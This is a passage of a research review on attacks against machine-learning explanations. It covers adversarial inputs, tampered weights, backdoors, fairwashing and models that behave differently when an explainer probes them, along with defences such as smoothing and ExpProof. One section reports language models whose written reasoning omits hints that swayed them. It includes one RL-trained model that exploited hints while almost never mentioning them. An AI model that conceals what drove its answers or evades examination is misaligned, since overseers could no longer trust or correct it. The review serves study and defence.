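*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the predictions and explanations that the service returns, not a copy of the model. In one step instead of thousands, the attacker finds the class that the model ranks second most likely for the image, takes another image that strongly represents that class, and faintly blends that image's most important pixels into the original.

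The attack's effect depends on the model. Pesce and colleagues measured the total change in the explanation as a percentage of the original. When the attacker blended in a tenth of the second image's important features at the faintest level, SHAP explanations for a vision transformer changed by 72%, compared with 32% for random noise of the same strength. On ResNet-18, an older type of network, the attack changed them by 38% and noise by 35%. When the attacker blended in only 1% of the features, noise changed ResNet-18's explanations more than the attack did. The model's confidence moved by about one percentage point or less in all these cases.

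The attack clearly works on the transformer, but on ResNet-18 much of the change seems to occur because almost any disturbance would alter the explanations. The comparison with noisy images also slightly favours the attack, because the attacked images differed more from the originals. The attacker cannot control where the new highlights appear, so a change of 72% does not mean that a radiologist would look in the wrong place.

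### Changing the training data or the weights

A provider that downloads a model or pays another firm to train one may receive a model that someone has tampered with. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, Heo and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker who can adjust a model's weights can swap the explanations of two classes, or make the model produce one chosen explanation for every input. The attacker must keep the predictions about as accurate as before, or the provider will notice the tampering when it tests the model.

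*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why such a model can pass the tests. Real data usually occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. An attacker can leave the model's outputs unchanged on that part and freely choose how they change in directions that lead away from it.

Suppose the loan form has a fourth entry, credit used, that always equals debt for real applicants. An attacker changes the model to

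new score = old score + k · (debt − credit used).

The part in brackets is zero for every real applicant, so the value of k does not affect their scores. But the gradient for debt is now −0.8 + k. With k = 1 it is +0.2, and the explanation suggests that more debt would help. Accuracy tests on real applications cannot detect this change.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Noppel and colleagues showed in 2023 that a backdoor can falsify explanations as well as predictions. The case studies in Noppel's 2026 dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, include an Android malware detector and a defence that relies on explanations. A heat map may not expose the trigger of such a backdoor, because the attacker can train the model to keep the trigger out of the explanation.

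Attackers who can access only the training data have fewer options. They could surround a chosen record with poisoned ones to change its explanation, but Noppel and Wressnegger think this would take a lot of effort even for a few records. In his dissertation, Noppel uses poisoned training data to create a backdoor that forces the prediction, then makes a small change to each input to forge a suitable explanation. The attacker therefore does not need to plan the false explanation before the model is trained.

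Developers might also make explanations misleading by accident. Some add a penalty during training when an explanation highlights the background of an image instead of the object, hoping the model will stop relying on the background. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this closely resembles an attack on the weights. The model may learn to produce the desired heat map while still using the background.

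### Changing the explainer

An intruder with access to the explainer can alter an explanation without changing the model or the input. In the loan example, the intruder could tamper with the reference data used for SHAP. Comparing the refused applicant with mortgage customers, whose average debt was 3, changed her SHAP value for debt from −0.8 to 0. An intruder can get the same result by adding 25 invented records with a debt of 7 to a file of 100 records whose average debt is 2, which raises the average to 3.

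An attacker who controls the entire system can alter explanations even more easily, by sending predictions from the real model and explanations from a different one. No test of the predictions will then find a fault. Noppel and Wressnegger treat this control as the strongest form of access, and a dishonest provider has it.

Ordinary security measures work better here than against changes to inputs. The lender can restrict who may edit the reference file, and a digital signature on the approved version would expose the 25 new records. The lender can protect the weights the same way once it has a model it trusts. A signature on an application does not help if the attacker is the person entitled to submit it.

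### Six attacks in security applications

Mia and Pritom tested six published attacks on data about phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent websites. In each, the attacker wants to change the explanation without changing the prediction. The table shows who could carry out each attack and how hard it is, according to Mia and Pritom. They use "auditor" to mean someone who may put a wrapper around the model or change the explainer's settings.

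| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker needs | Explainer attacked | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | Auditor | Knowledge of the protected features | SHAP | Easy |
| Scaffolding | Auditor | Training samples and a way to recognise the explainer's artificial inputs | SHAP, LIME | Medium |
| Data poisoning | Anyone | A target explanation | SHAP | Hard |
| Black-box attack | Anyone | A target explanation | Gradient methods | Hard |
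| Makrut | Auditor | Access to the model and LIME's settings | LIME | Hard |
| Biased sampling | Auditor | Training samples | SHAP | Hard |

Makrut shows that an insider can retrain a model so that its final decisions stay the same but the scores behind them change. LIME fits its explanation to those scores, so the explanation changes too.

The two attacks that anyone can attempt are in the hardest category, and the easier ones require a privileged position. Outsiders are therefore a smaller threat to these explanations than staff or contractors, at least with these six methods. The black-box attack on images by Pesce and colleagues suggests that this could change, but they have not yet tested it on the tabular data that security tools commonly use.

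### How SHAP values drift under attack

Attacks on a model's predictions can also change its explanations. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) attacked the predictions of classifiers for phishing addresses and network traffic, and measured how much the SHAP values changed. They compared a random forest with XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees.

To summarise the movement, they defined an explainability stability index:

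ESI = 1 − average of D(ε) / D(ε_max),

where D(ε) is the average change in the SHAP values when the attacker may alter each feature by up to ε, and the average runs over all sizes of change up to the maximum, 0.3 standard deviations. A higher index means that the explanation holds up longer as the changes grow. If the SHAP values moved in proportion to ε, the index would be 0.5.

ZOO and Square Attack are two ways of attacking a model through queries alone. The index came out as follows.

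| Dataset | Forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15, network intrusions | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, traffic from connected devices | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021, encrypted traffic | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

All the values are well below 0.5, so most of the movement came at the smaller changes tested. The lowest is 0.056, which the formula gives if the SHAP values move their full distance at the smallest change and then stay there.

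ZOO estimates a gradient by changing one feature at a time. XGBoost's output changes in steps and is flat between them, so these estimates are close to zero and the attack adds little more than random noise. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy was 98.1% without the attack and 98.0% with it, but its SHAP values still changed. An operator who checks only whether predictions stay accurate under attack may therefore miss damage to the explanations.

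The results are weaker evidence of which model is safer. The index compares each model with its own largest movement, so a model whose SHAP values barely move can score worse than one whose values move a lot. On the encrypted traffic, XGBoost scored better under Square Attack although its values moved about ten times as far as the forest's. That ratio is hard to interpret because the two sets of SHAP values are in different units. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the ZOO comparison with five random seeds, and the forest scored better with every seed on only one of the four datasets.

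The attacks changed byte and packet counts independently, so some of the altered records could not exist in practice. But none of the attacks was designed to change the SHAP values, so an attack designed to do so might change them more.

### What it means for an explanation to be robust

A vendor may advertise robust explanations without saying what kind of change they withstand. Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use "robust explanations" for different properties, and arranged those properties in a hierarchy. Each property limits how much the explanation may change and specifies which pairs of inputs the limit covers.

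The strictest limit requires identical explanations. A second, called Lipschitz continuity, allows the explanation to change by at most K times as much as the input. The loosest allows any change up to a fixed size ε. The guarantee is stronger when the limit covers more pairs of inputs. It may cover all pairs, only pairs within a distance δ of each other, only pairs with the same prediction, or only pairs that meet both conditions.

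A Lipschitz limit of K guarantees a fixed limit of ε = Kδ for inputs within δ of each other. In the loan model, the SHAP values change by at most 0.8 times as much as the application, because 0.8 is the largest weight. The explanations for any two applications within 0.5 of each other therefore differ by at most 0.4. A fixed limit does not guarantee a Lipschitz limit, since an explanation could jump by 0.4 between two almost identical applications and still stay within the fixed limit.

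The strongest guarantee, that every input has the same explanation, would be useless because nobody could learn anything from the explanation. Guaranteeing one explanation per class would be little better. A provider can make a guarantee about one input or about all of them. In the two-test model, the applicant with an income of 2.99 and a debt of 3.00 is only 0.007 from the corner, so her gradient is certain to stay the same only within that distance. For someone with an income of 1 and a debt of 3, the safe distance is 1.4. Researchers can calculate such distances for gradients of neural networks built from the same kind of kinked units, but Noppel and Wressnegger list guarantees for other explanation methods as an open problem.

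The provider must also decide which attackers to defend against. Limiting how much explanations differ between inputs with the same prediction is enough to stop an attacker who wants to keep the prediction and change the explanation, but not one who changes both. Stable explanations can also help an attacker who wants to change the prediction and keep a harmless-looking explanation. The provider could require the explanation to change noticeably whenever the prediction does, but that would help an attacker who wants to disrupt both. Noppel and Wressnegger offer no way to satisfy all these requirements together.

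### Defences

Smoothing is the best-supported defence against altered inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original heat maps by lowering β, and the smoothed explanations remained much harder to manipulate even when the attacker targeted the smoothing directly. SmoothGrad worked about as well but typically needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Levine and colleagues used a related method, randomised smoothing, to guarantee with high probability that some of the most important features would stay in the explanation.

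Developers can also train the model itself to have a less curved surface, or train it on manipulated inputs to keep its explanations stable. Noppel's dissertation develops the second approach. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) presents a model that produces its own explanations. Its explanations changed less than LIME's in one attack, but a single attack is not enough to show that such models are safer in general.

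None of this removes a false explanation that an attacker has built into the weights. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a defence against that, tangent space projection, which keeps only the part of a gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. In the example with the duplicate debt entry, debt and credit used always rise together, so the projection splits their joint effect equally and gives each −0.4, whatever k the attacker chose. The method needs clean data to learn those directions, so an attacker who can also alter that data might defeat it.

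A provider can combine several explainers. An attack designed for one often fails on others, so if the lender averaged five explanations of equal size, one forged explanation would contribute only a fifth of the result. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that attacks sometimes carry over between related methods, especially when the attacker designs them to. Five variants of the gradient would therefore protect less than five methods that work differently.

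The lender might instead choose one of the five explainers at random for each request, so that the attacker would not know which to target. Noppel and Wressnegger do not include this among their robust explanation methods. An attack that fools one explainer would still succeed one time in five, and the attacker could try again. Two honest applicants with the same record could also receive different reasons. Averaging seems better unless running all five takes too much computation.

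### Robust explanations and useful advice

Even without an attacker, a provider may be unable to give every applicant advice that is both stable and useful. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved this for feature attributions and counterfactuals in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022). They call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that the person can make and that gets her the result she wants. The explanation only has to get the direction right, and if no such change exists, any explanation qualifies. They use "robust" to mean continuous, so a tiny change in the input never makes the explanation jump.

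Suppose a lender approves loans of up to 10 and secured loans of 20 or more, but nothing in between. Its score is |amount − 15| − 5, and it approves scores of 0 or above. An applicant can change the amount by at most 6. At 13 she can only get a loan by asking for less, so the explanation must be negative, and at 17 only by asking for more, so it must be positive. If the explanation is continuous, it must therefore be zero somewhere between 14 and 16. There it gives her no direction, although she could get a loan by asking for either less or more.

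Fokkema and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, for any measure of the person's benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some continuous model causes this conflict. Even a simple model can cause it. For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad returns 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though moving in either direction would raise the output.

They also built an automated check for profile photographs, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a card for the Dutch railways. The check rejects a photograph if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP and gradient methods all produced flat maps that gave the user no useful direction, although making the background darker would have solved the problem.

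The theorem does not apply to the loan formula, because the formula's boundary is flat and the nearest counterfactual moves smoothly as the application changes. More generally, Fokkema and colleagues proved that nearest counterfactuals are useful and continuous if the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning any point between two approved inputs is also approved. In the example, usefulness and continuity conflict because amounts of 10 and 20 are approved but 15 is not.

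A provider can also avoid the conflict by offering more than one option. For example, a lender could tell an applicant who asks for 15 that she may reduce the amount to 10 or raise it to 20. If the lender gives only one recommendation, Fokkema and colleagues favour keeping the advice useful and accepting occasional jumps. Someone could then turn "borrow 10" into "borrow 20" by changing the recorded amount from 14.9 to 15.1. An honest correction of the same size would have the same effect, so the jump alone is not evidence of tampering.

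## Whether the recipient can check the provider's explanation

An honest lender can protect its explanations from outsiders, but the lender itself may be a greater risk to the applicant. A lender that rejects an applicant for an illegal reason has a strong motive to give her a different one.

### One explanation proves nothing

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a provider to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will hide this by giving each person an excuse they are likely to accept, such as their white shoes. The person can see that their shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer turns away other people in white shoes.

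Suppose the lender adds age to its loan form and secretly holds anyone over 60 to a stricter standard, subtracting 2.0 at the end of the formula instead of 1.0. A 70-year-old applies with the average record, (4, 2, 5). The lender can then deceive her as follows:

1. It applies its real model. She scores 2.4 − 1.6 + 1.0 − 2.0 = −0.2, and the lender refuses her.
2. It looks for a second model that ignores age and also refuses her. The stricter formula, applied to everyone, will do.
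3. It explains the second model. The letter says that her debt was too high and that she would have got the loan with a debt of 1.75.

Le Merrer and Trédan allow the applicant to check that the letter describes her own application and that the reasons fit a refusal. This letter passes both checks. If she paid her debt down to 1.75 and applied again, she would get the loan, because the advice is correct for people over 60. The letter leaves out only that a 40-year-old with her original record would have scored 0.8 and been approved.

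A provider can always find such a cover story. Every possible model that ignores age can be paired with its opposite, which approves everyone the first refuses and refuses everyone it approves. Exactly one model in each pair refuses this applicant, so the lender could use half of all the models that ignore age as a cover story. Many would be absurd, such as one that refuses only her, so this proof does not show that a believable one is easy to find.

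However, Le Merrer and Trédan give a method for producing believable cover stories for decision trees. The provider deletes every test on a forbidden feature and keeps the branch that the applicant's own value leads to. The shorter tree uses rules from the real model and reaches the same decision about her. The stricter loan formula is a cover story of the same kind.

If the lender published its formula, as advocates of interpretable models would prefer, one application could be enough to reveal that the lender hadn't followed it. The applicant could work out that she should have scored 0.8 and ask why the lender refused her.

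### Looking for contradictory pairs

A lender that keeps its model secret still risks contradicting itself. If the 70-year-old compares decisions with a 40-year-old who has the same income, debt and years in work, they will find that the lender refused one and approved the other. A model that ignores age could not have made both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applications an incoherent pair, and prove that a model has at least one such pair if and only if its decisions depend on a forbidden feature.

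One incoherent pair is therefore enough to show that the lender's explanation is false. Failing to find one does not prove the explanation true unless every possible application has been tried, which is impractical for a model with many features. Because the pair consists of decisions rather than explanations, it supports Bordt and colleagues' view that an examiner who can submit test cases learns little more from the provider's reasons. The letter still has some value as evidence because it records the claim that the pair contradicts.

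To see how hard such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single entry), age, and whether the person was a foreigner. They then gave each of 50 customers the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn. Changing all four features at once changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. When they changed one feature at a time, the rate was lowest for sex and marital status, at 0.27%, and highest for being a foreigner, at 2.27%.

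At these rates, a tester needs about 107 attempts for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent pair if she changes all four features, and about 1,700 if she changes only sex and marital status. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to a 99.9% chance.) Picking a forbidden feature at random and giving it a random value succeeded more often, in 8.09% of attempts, but it produces odd profiles that a provider might notice.

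Nobody had designed these networks to discriminate, and a strongly biased lender would be easier to catch. For example, a lender might approve 70% of men and 56% of women with matching records, where every woman it approves would also have been approved as a man. Its decisions would then differ in 14% of matched pairs, so testing 31 pairs would give a 99% chance of finding at least one difference. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.8, the threshold in a U.S. rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in employment.

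Limits on queries obstruct this kind of testing. A lender that allows each account 100 requests, to slow down competitors trying to copy its model, also stops a lone tester before she reaches 107 pairs. It may block her altogether, since her invented applications look much like those of a competitor copying the model. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool what they receive, and cite researchers who used 43 accounts to study Uber's prices. Applicants who pool their letters would need to remove personal data first, including any SHAP values that could reveal it.

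### Models that recognise the test

An examiner with access to the model might ignore the lender's letters and run LIME or SHAP herself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest provider can prepare for this too. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, and many of these are unrealistic because the methods change features without regard to one another. They might produce a 22-year-old who has worked for 30 years. A provider can exploit this by building a model m of the form

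m(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real application, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is a biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Real applicants get biased decisions, while the explainer mostly sees the harmless model. To tell the two kinds of input apart, the provider takes real records, makes artificial versions of them and trains an ordinary classifier on the mixture. This is the scaffolding attack that Mia and Pritom rated as of medium difficulty.

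Slack and colleagues tested the attack with models that based their decisions only on race or sex. The datasets covered 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 U.S. communities and their crime rates, and the 1,000 German bank customers. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation when the harmless model used one feature. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased model on real records.

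| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Biased decisions kept when fooling SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME reproduced every biased decision, so the provider could hide its discrimination without reducing it. SHAP was harder to fool. Its values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the credit over several features when no single one stands out. When the harmless model used two features, the attack kept race from ranking first in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. Hiding the discrimination from SHAP also reduced it somewhat, because the classifier mistook some real records for artificial ones.

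Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an examiner is more likely to catch a manipulated model if she uses both and doesn't announce her choice in advance. She could also test the model directly on matched pairs of realistic applications that differ only in race. A model that decides on race alone produces different decisions within a pair, because the provider gains nothing from the bias unless it affects realistic applications. This test still works even though the attack makes a LIME or SHAP report that shows no bias unreliable as evidence of fairness.

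### Detecting the disguise

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes a way to catch models that switch behaviour. Such a model's decisions on artificial inputs often clash with its decisions on similar real ones. For each input, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) finds the nearest real records (15 in the experiments) and computes

score = d_other / (d_other + d_same),

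where d_same is the distance to neighbours with the same decision and d_other the distance to neighbours with the opposite one. Suppose the model approves an artificial applicant whose refused neighbours are 0.5 away and whose approved neighbours are 2 away. The score is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2, which is low enough to look suspicious. The examiner then compares the scores of the explainer's artificial inputs with those of real records. If the artificial ones are much more suspicious as a group, the model is probably treating them differently on purpose.

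On the datasets that Slack and colleagues had used, the method caught every attack without a false alarm if the examiner set the alarm threshold between 0 and 0.12 for SHAP, or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The range for LIME is narrow because its artificial inputs are so unrealistic that an undisguised COMPAS model scored 0.11, while a disguised model for the communities dataset scored only 0.12. An examiner has to set the threshold before she knows which models are disguised, so the method looks usable with SHAP but fragile with LIME.

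The examiner can also use the scores to repair an explanation, by discarding the suspicious artificial inputs, generating new ones and running the explainer on those that remain. This usually made the hidden feature prominent again, although in one LIME test, race did not return to the top rank.

The examiner needs permission to send many queries and realistic records of her own, which can be expensive to collect. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* advises spacing the queries out to avoid making the provider suspicious. Its experiments did not cover a provider that uses the disguise only occasionally, which would be harder to detect.

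### Choosing a flattering surrogate

A provider can also mislead people without building a special model. Suppose a group of rejected applicants complains, and the company publishes a short list of rules as a summary of how its model works. Many different lists would summarise a complex model about equally well, and the company can pick the one that makes it look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the choice with a program called LaundryML, which searches for rule lists that minimise

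(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · length.

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the real model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A larger β gives more weight to making the rules look fair, and λ keeps the list of rules short. The program returns many candidate lists, and the company chooses among them.

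On the Adult census data, the real model predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, with a gap of 13 percentage points. The chosen rules agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On COMPAS records, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the rules, with 74.8% agreement. A rule predicting a low income for everyone in the census data would also agree with the model on most people and would have no gap, so high agreement there is weaker evidence of a faithful explanation than it may seem.

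Explanations for individuals were easier to falsify. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the model had rejected. Among people with records similar to each woman's, the model treated men and women noticeably differently. With a high enough β, the researchers found a set of rules for every woman that gave her actual decision and showed no difference between the men and women in that group.

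With 90.8% agreement, about 9 people in 100 would get a decision that contradicts the published rules, so complainants who compared their decisions might notice. The company could reply that any summary has exceptions, but as Le Merrer and Trédan point out, a provider that claims to be showing its actual model can't use that excuse. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that flattering rules also held up for people outside the group that complained and could serve for other models, which makes them harder to detect. They propose measuring how fair or unfair a surrogate can look while still closely matching the real model. If closely matching surrogates show gaps ranging from 2 to 15 points, an examiner should give little weight to the one the company chose.

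### Proving that the explanation came from the real model

The lender deceived the 70-year-old by explaining a different model from the one that refused her. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that prevents this without revealing the model. It uses two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short string computed from secret data, here the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender cannot later produce different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

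Before accepting applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights. It also either commits to the settings of its explainer, a version of LIME, or makes them public. When someone applies, the lender returns its decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The applicant's software checks the proof.

LIME's samples are random, so a dishonest lender might keep drawing new ones until it liked the explanation. To prevent this, the lender commits to one random number in advance and the applicant supplies another. The sum of the two numbers determines the samples, so neither side can choose them.

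Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation. To reduce it, Yadav and colleagues prove only that LIME's answer lies within a small margin of the best possible one, which is quicker to verify than repeating the search for the best-fitting linear model inside the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on Adult, German Credit and another credit dataset. The neural networks had two layers of 16 hidden units, and LIME used 300 samples. The lender's server took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant took about 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof was at most about 13 kilobytes.

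A second version first searches for a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This helps when an applicant is so far from the boundary that all the samples get the same decision, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. Generating the proof took 4.85 minutes, and checking it took 0.30 seconds. A loan applicant can wait a few minutes for a decision, but a busy service would need a lot of hardware.

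A valid proof shows that the lender used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and that it followed the agreed procedure. Everyone must receive the same commitment, because a lender that gave each applicant a different one could still invent a model for each. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and explanation reveal, although a competitor may be able to use decisions and explanations to copy the model.

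The proof does not show that LIME describes the model well. If the 70-year-old's lender used ExpProof, its committed model would have to include the rule about age. But LIME samples only inputs close to hers. If the samples cover ages 67 to 73, the stricter standard applies to all of them, so age makes no difference within the sample and LIME could give it no weight. She would then receive a valid proof of an explanation that does not mention age.

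The proof also does not show that the model is fair. A lender could commit to a model like the one Slack and colleagues built, run LIME on it as agreed and prove that it had done so. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot stop a provider from training a model to give biased decisions and innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of how the provider trained the model, a technique other researchers are developing. Fixing the explainer's settings in advance stops a lender from changing them for each applicant, but the lender can still choose settings that make it look better overall.

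Even with these gaps, ExpProof means the applicant no longer has to collect other people's letters to find out whether the lender explained the wrong model. An examiner still has to test the committed model for discrimination, but the commitment makes that test more useful, because the lender cannot replace an approved model without publishing a new commitment.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

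When a language model writes out its reasoning, the explanation comes from the model, so a reader cannot compare it with the output of a separate explainer. Researchers use a method similar to matched pairs to test whether the written reasoning is faithful. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

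Chen and colleagues ran a widely cited version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail is a poor sign of honesty. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint and then used it.

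Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was a user's stated opinion.

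Low rates are therefore not inevitable, but even in the best result, about one influenced answer in ten does not acknowledge the influence. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also covers only an influence that the researcher planted. An explanation that mentions the hint may still be wrong about how much it mattered, and an ordinary user seldom knows which influence to look for. If a lender used a language model to assess loan applications, an applicant could not test whether a branch manager's note had affected the result unless she knew that the note existed.

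In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. He concludes that the models recognise the hints' influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but the reader misses the information either way. A provider that hides the raw reasoning to prevent copying leaves users with the part that mentions hints least often.

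Training can make the problem worse. Young reports that a model Chen and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, learned to exploit hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Other researchers, including Baker and colleagues, argue that unfaithful reasoning can still help an overseer, because it may reveal a plan to misbehave even if it omits some influences on the answer. That benefit may not last. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

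Researchers are also looking inside models for signs of unfaithful reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the activity of a model's layers into words as the model writes each part of its reasoning, then trains a classifier to recognise where the written reasoning departs from that activity. Someone who runs a model with public weights could use such a method, but a customer of a hosted service cannot see the layers and would have to trust the provider to report the result. A zero-knowledge proof might in principle remove the need for trust, but ExpProof took over a minute to prove one explanation of a network with 32 hidden units, and large language models are many orders of magnitude bigger.

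## How explanations help attacks on a model's predictions

An attacker who wants a model to give a wrong answer must first learn which inputs to change, and can learn this from an accurate explanation. Signatures and proofs that an explanation is genuine don't prevent this. If anything, they help the attacker by showing that he can rely on the explanation.

### Narrowing the search

Attackers can change the inputs to a deployed model so that it makes wrong predictions, which is called evasion, or corrupt its training data, which is called poisoning. In both cases they have to choose which features to change.

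The refused loan applicant at (3, 3, 5) could get approved by understating her debt by 0.75, overstating her income by 1 or claiming 3 extra years in work. An explanation shows her that debt has the largest weight, but with three features she could find this out by trial and error. A malware detector may use 2,351 features, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose eight of them. Ranking the features by SHAP value gives an attacker a short list to try, so explanations should help attackers most with models that have many features.

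A counterfactual helps an attacker even more, because it gives him the nearest input with a different outcome, which is what he is looking for. A loan applicant who reads that a debt of 2.25 would be low enough might pay off part of her loan, or she might falsely write 2.25 on the form. According to Nadeem and colleagues, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021) used counterfactuals to poison a malware classifier, copy a model and infer which records it was trained on. The review gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much the counterfactuals contributed.

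Sánchez Collado used counterfactuals to test models that predict which route a driver will take. Changing a route's length by 0.4 to 1.2 km could flip the prediction. The dissertation suggests that an attacker might influence such a model with fake listings of charging stations.

Explanations can also guide an attack on an opponent in a game. Nadeem and colleagues review work by Wu and colleagues in which a game-playing program used saliency maps to find which of its own actions most influenced its opponent. The program then changed those actions to confuse the opponent.

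### Targeted errors and general degradation

Suppose a lender retrains a large model every year on past loans, some of them supplied by brokers. A dishonest broker submits genuine records of reliable borrowers who all requested the same unusual amount and repayment term. The model may learn to treat that combination as a sign of reliability. The broker can then get bad applicants approved by having them request the same amount and term. This is a targeted attack on the model's integrity, and ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal it because the model treats everyone else as before.

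If the broker instead submits records full of errors, the model gets worse for everyone. Once the model is too unreliable to use, this becomes an attack on availability. The two aims can conflict. Sánchez Collado points out that an intruder usually wants a detection system to stay on, because an administrator who sees too many errors may disable it and start investigating.

### Poisoning malware detectors

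*Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attack of this kind, which is targeted. Security companies train malware detectors on files that the public submits. Antivirus programs label these files automatically, so an attacker can add files but can't choose their labels. The attacker therefore plants a pattern in harmless files, which the antivirus programs correctly label as harmless. If the detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless software, it will let through malware that carries the same pattern.

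The attacker uses SHAP to choose which features make up the pattern and what value each should have. He can pick values that the detector has little evidence about either way, so a few poisoned files are enough to influence it. Or he can copy combinations already common in harmless files, which makes the poisoned files harder to spot.

Severi and colleagues tested both strategies on EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training files. One of the models they attacked was a boosted-tree model. They tested it only on malware that the clean model had caught, so the baseline detection rate was 100%. With 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, and a pattern of eight features, the most effective attack reduced detection of marked malware to less than 3%. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so the company would have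 had little reason to suspect an attack.

A neural network was harder to poison. It still detected about 5% of marked malware when the pattern had 32 features, and the detection rate fell below 1% only with 128 features.

These attackers could set any feature to any value found in harmless files, which is unrealistic because many changes would break a program. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could safely edit in most Windows files. Even with these, some files were too large for the chosen pattern, and about a third of the malware they marked stopped behaving maliciously in a test environment. An attacker can discard those files and use the rest.

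According to Nadeem and colleagues, the SHAP-guided attack succeeded up to three times as often as a greedy method that did not use explanations. This comparison is the most direct measure of what the explanations added, because the strategies in the results above all used SHAP. However, the threefold figure comes from the most favourable case.

### Tests on smart-grid systems

Sánchez Collado compared attacks guided by explanations with unguided attacks on several systems used in electricity networks. The results are mixed and suggest that explanations sometimes guide attacks no better than chance.

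The evasion experiment targeted a detector of attacks on Modbus, a protocol that industrial controllers use to exchange commands. The attacker had full knowledge of two detection models, a random forest and a support-vector machine, and changed the two features that mattered most to both. The random forest's detection of denial-of-service traffic fell from 94.8% to 1%, and the support-vector machine's fell to zero. For commands that an intruder had modified, the same approach evaded the support-vector machine but increased the random forest's detection from 88.9% to 100%.

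For comparison, Sánchez Collado changed every possible pair of features by the same amount. The pair that SHAP ranked highest did the most damage. But the detector used only six features, which make 15 pairs, so an attacker who could test changes would soon have found the best pair without SHAP. The changes were also large, up to 59% of one feature's range. The experiment altered numbers in a dataset and didn't send working packets over a network.

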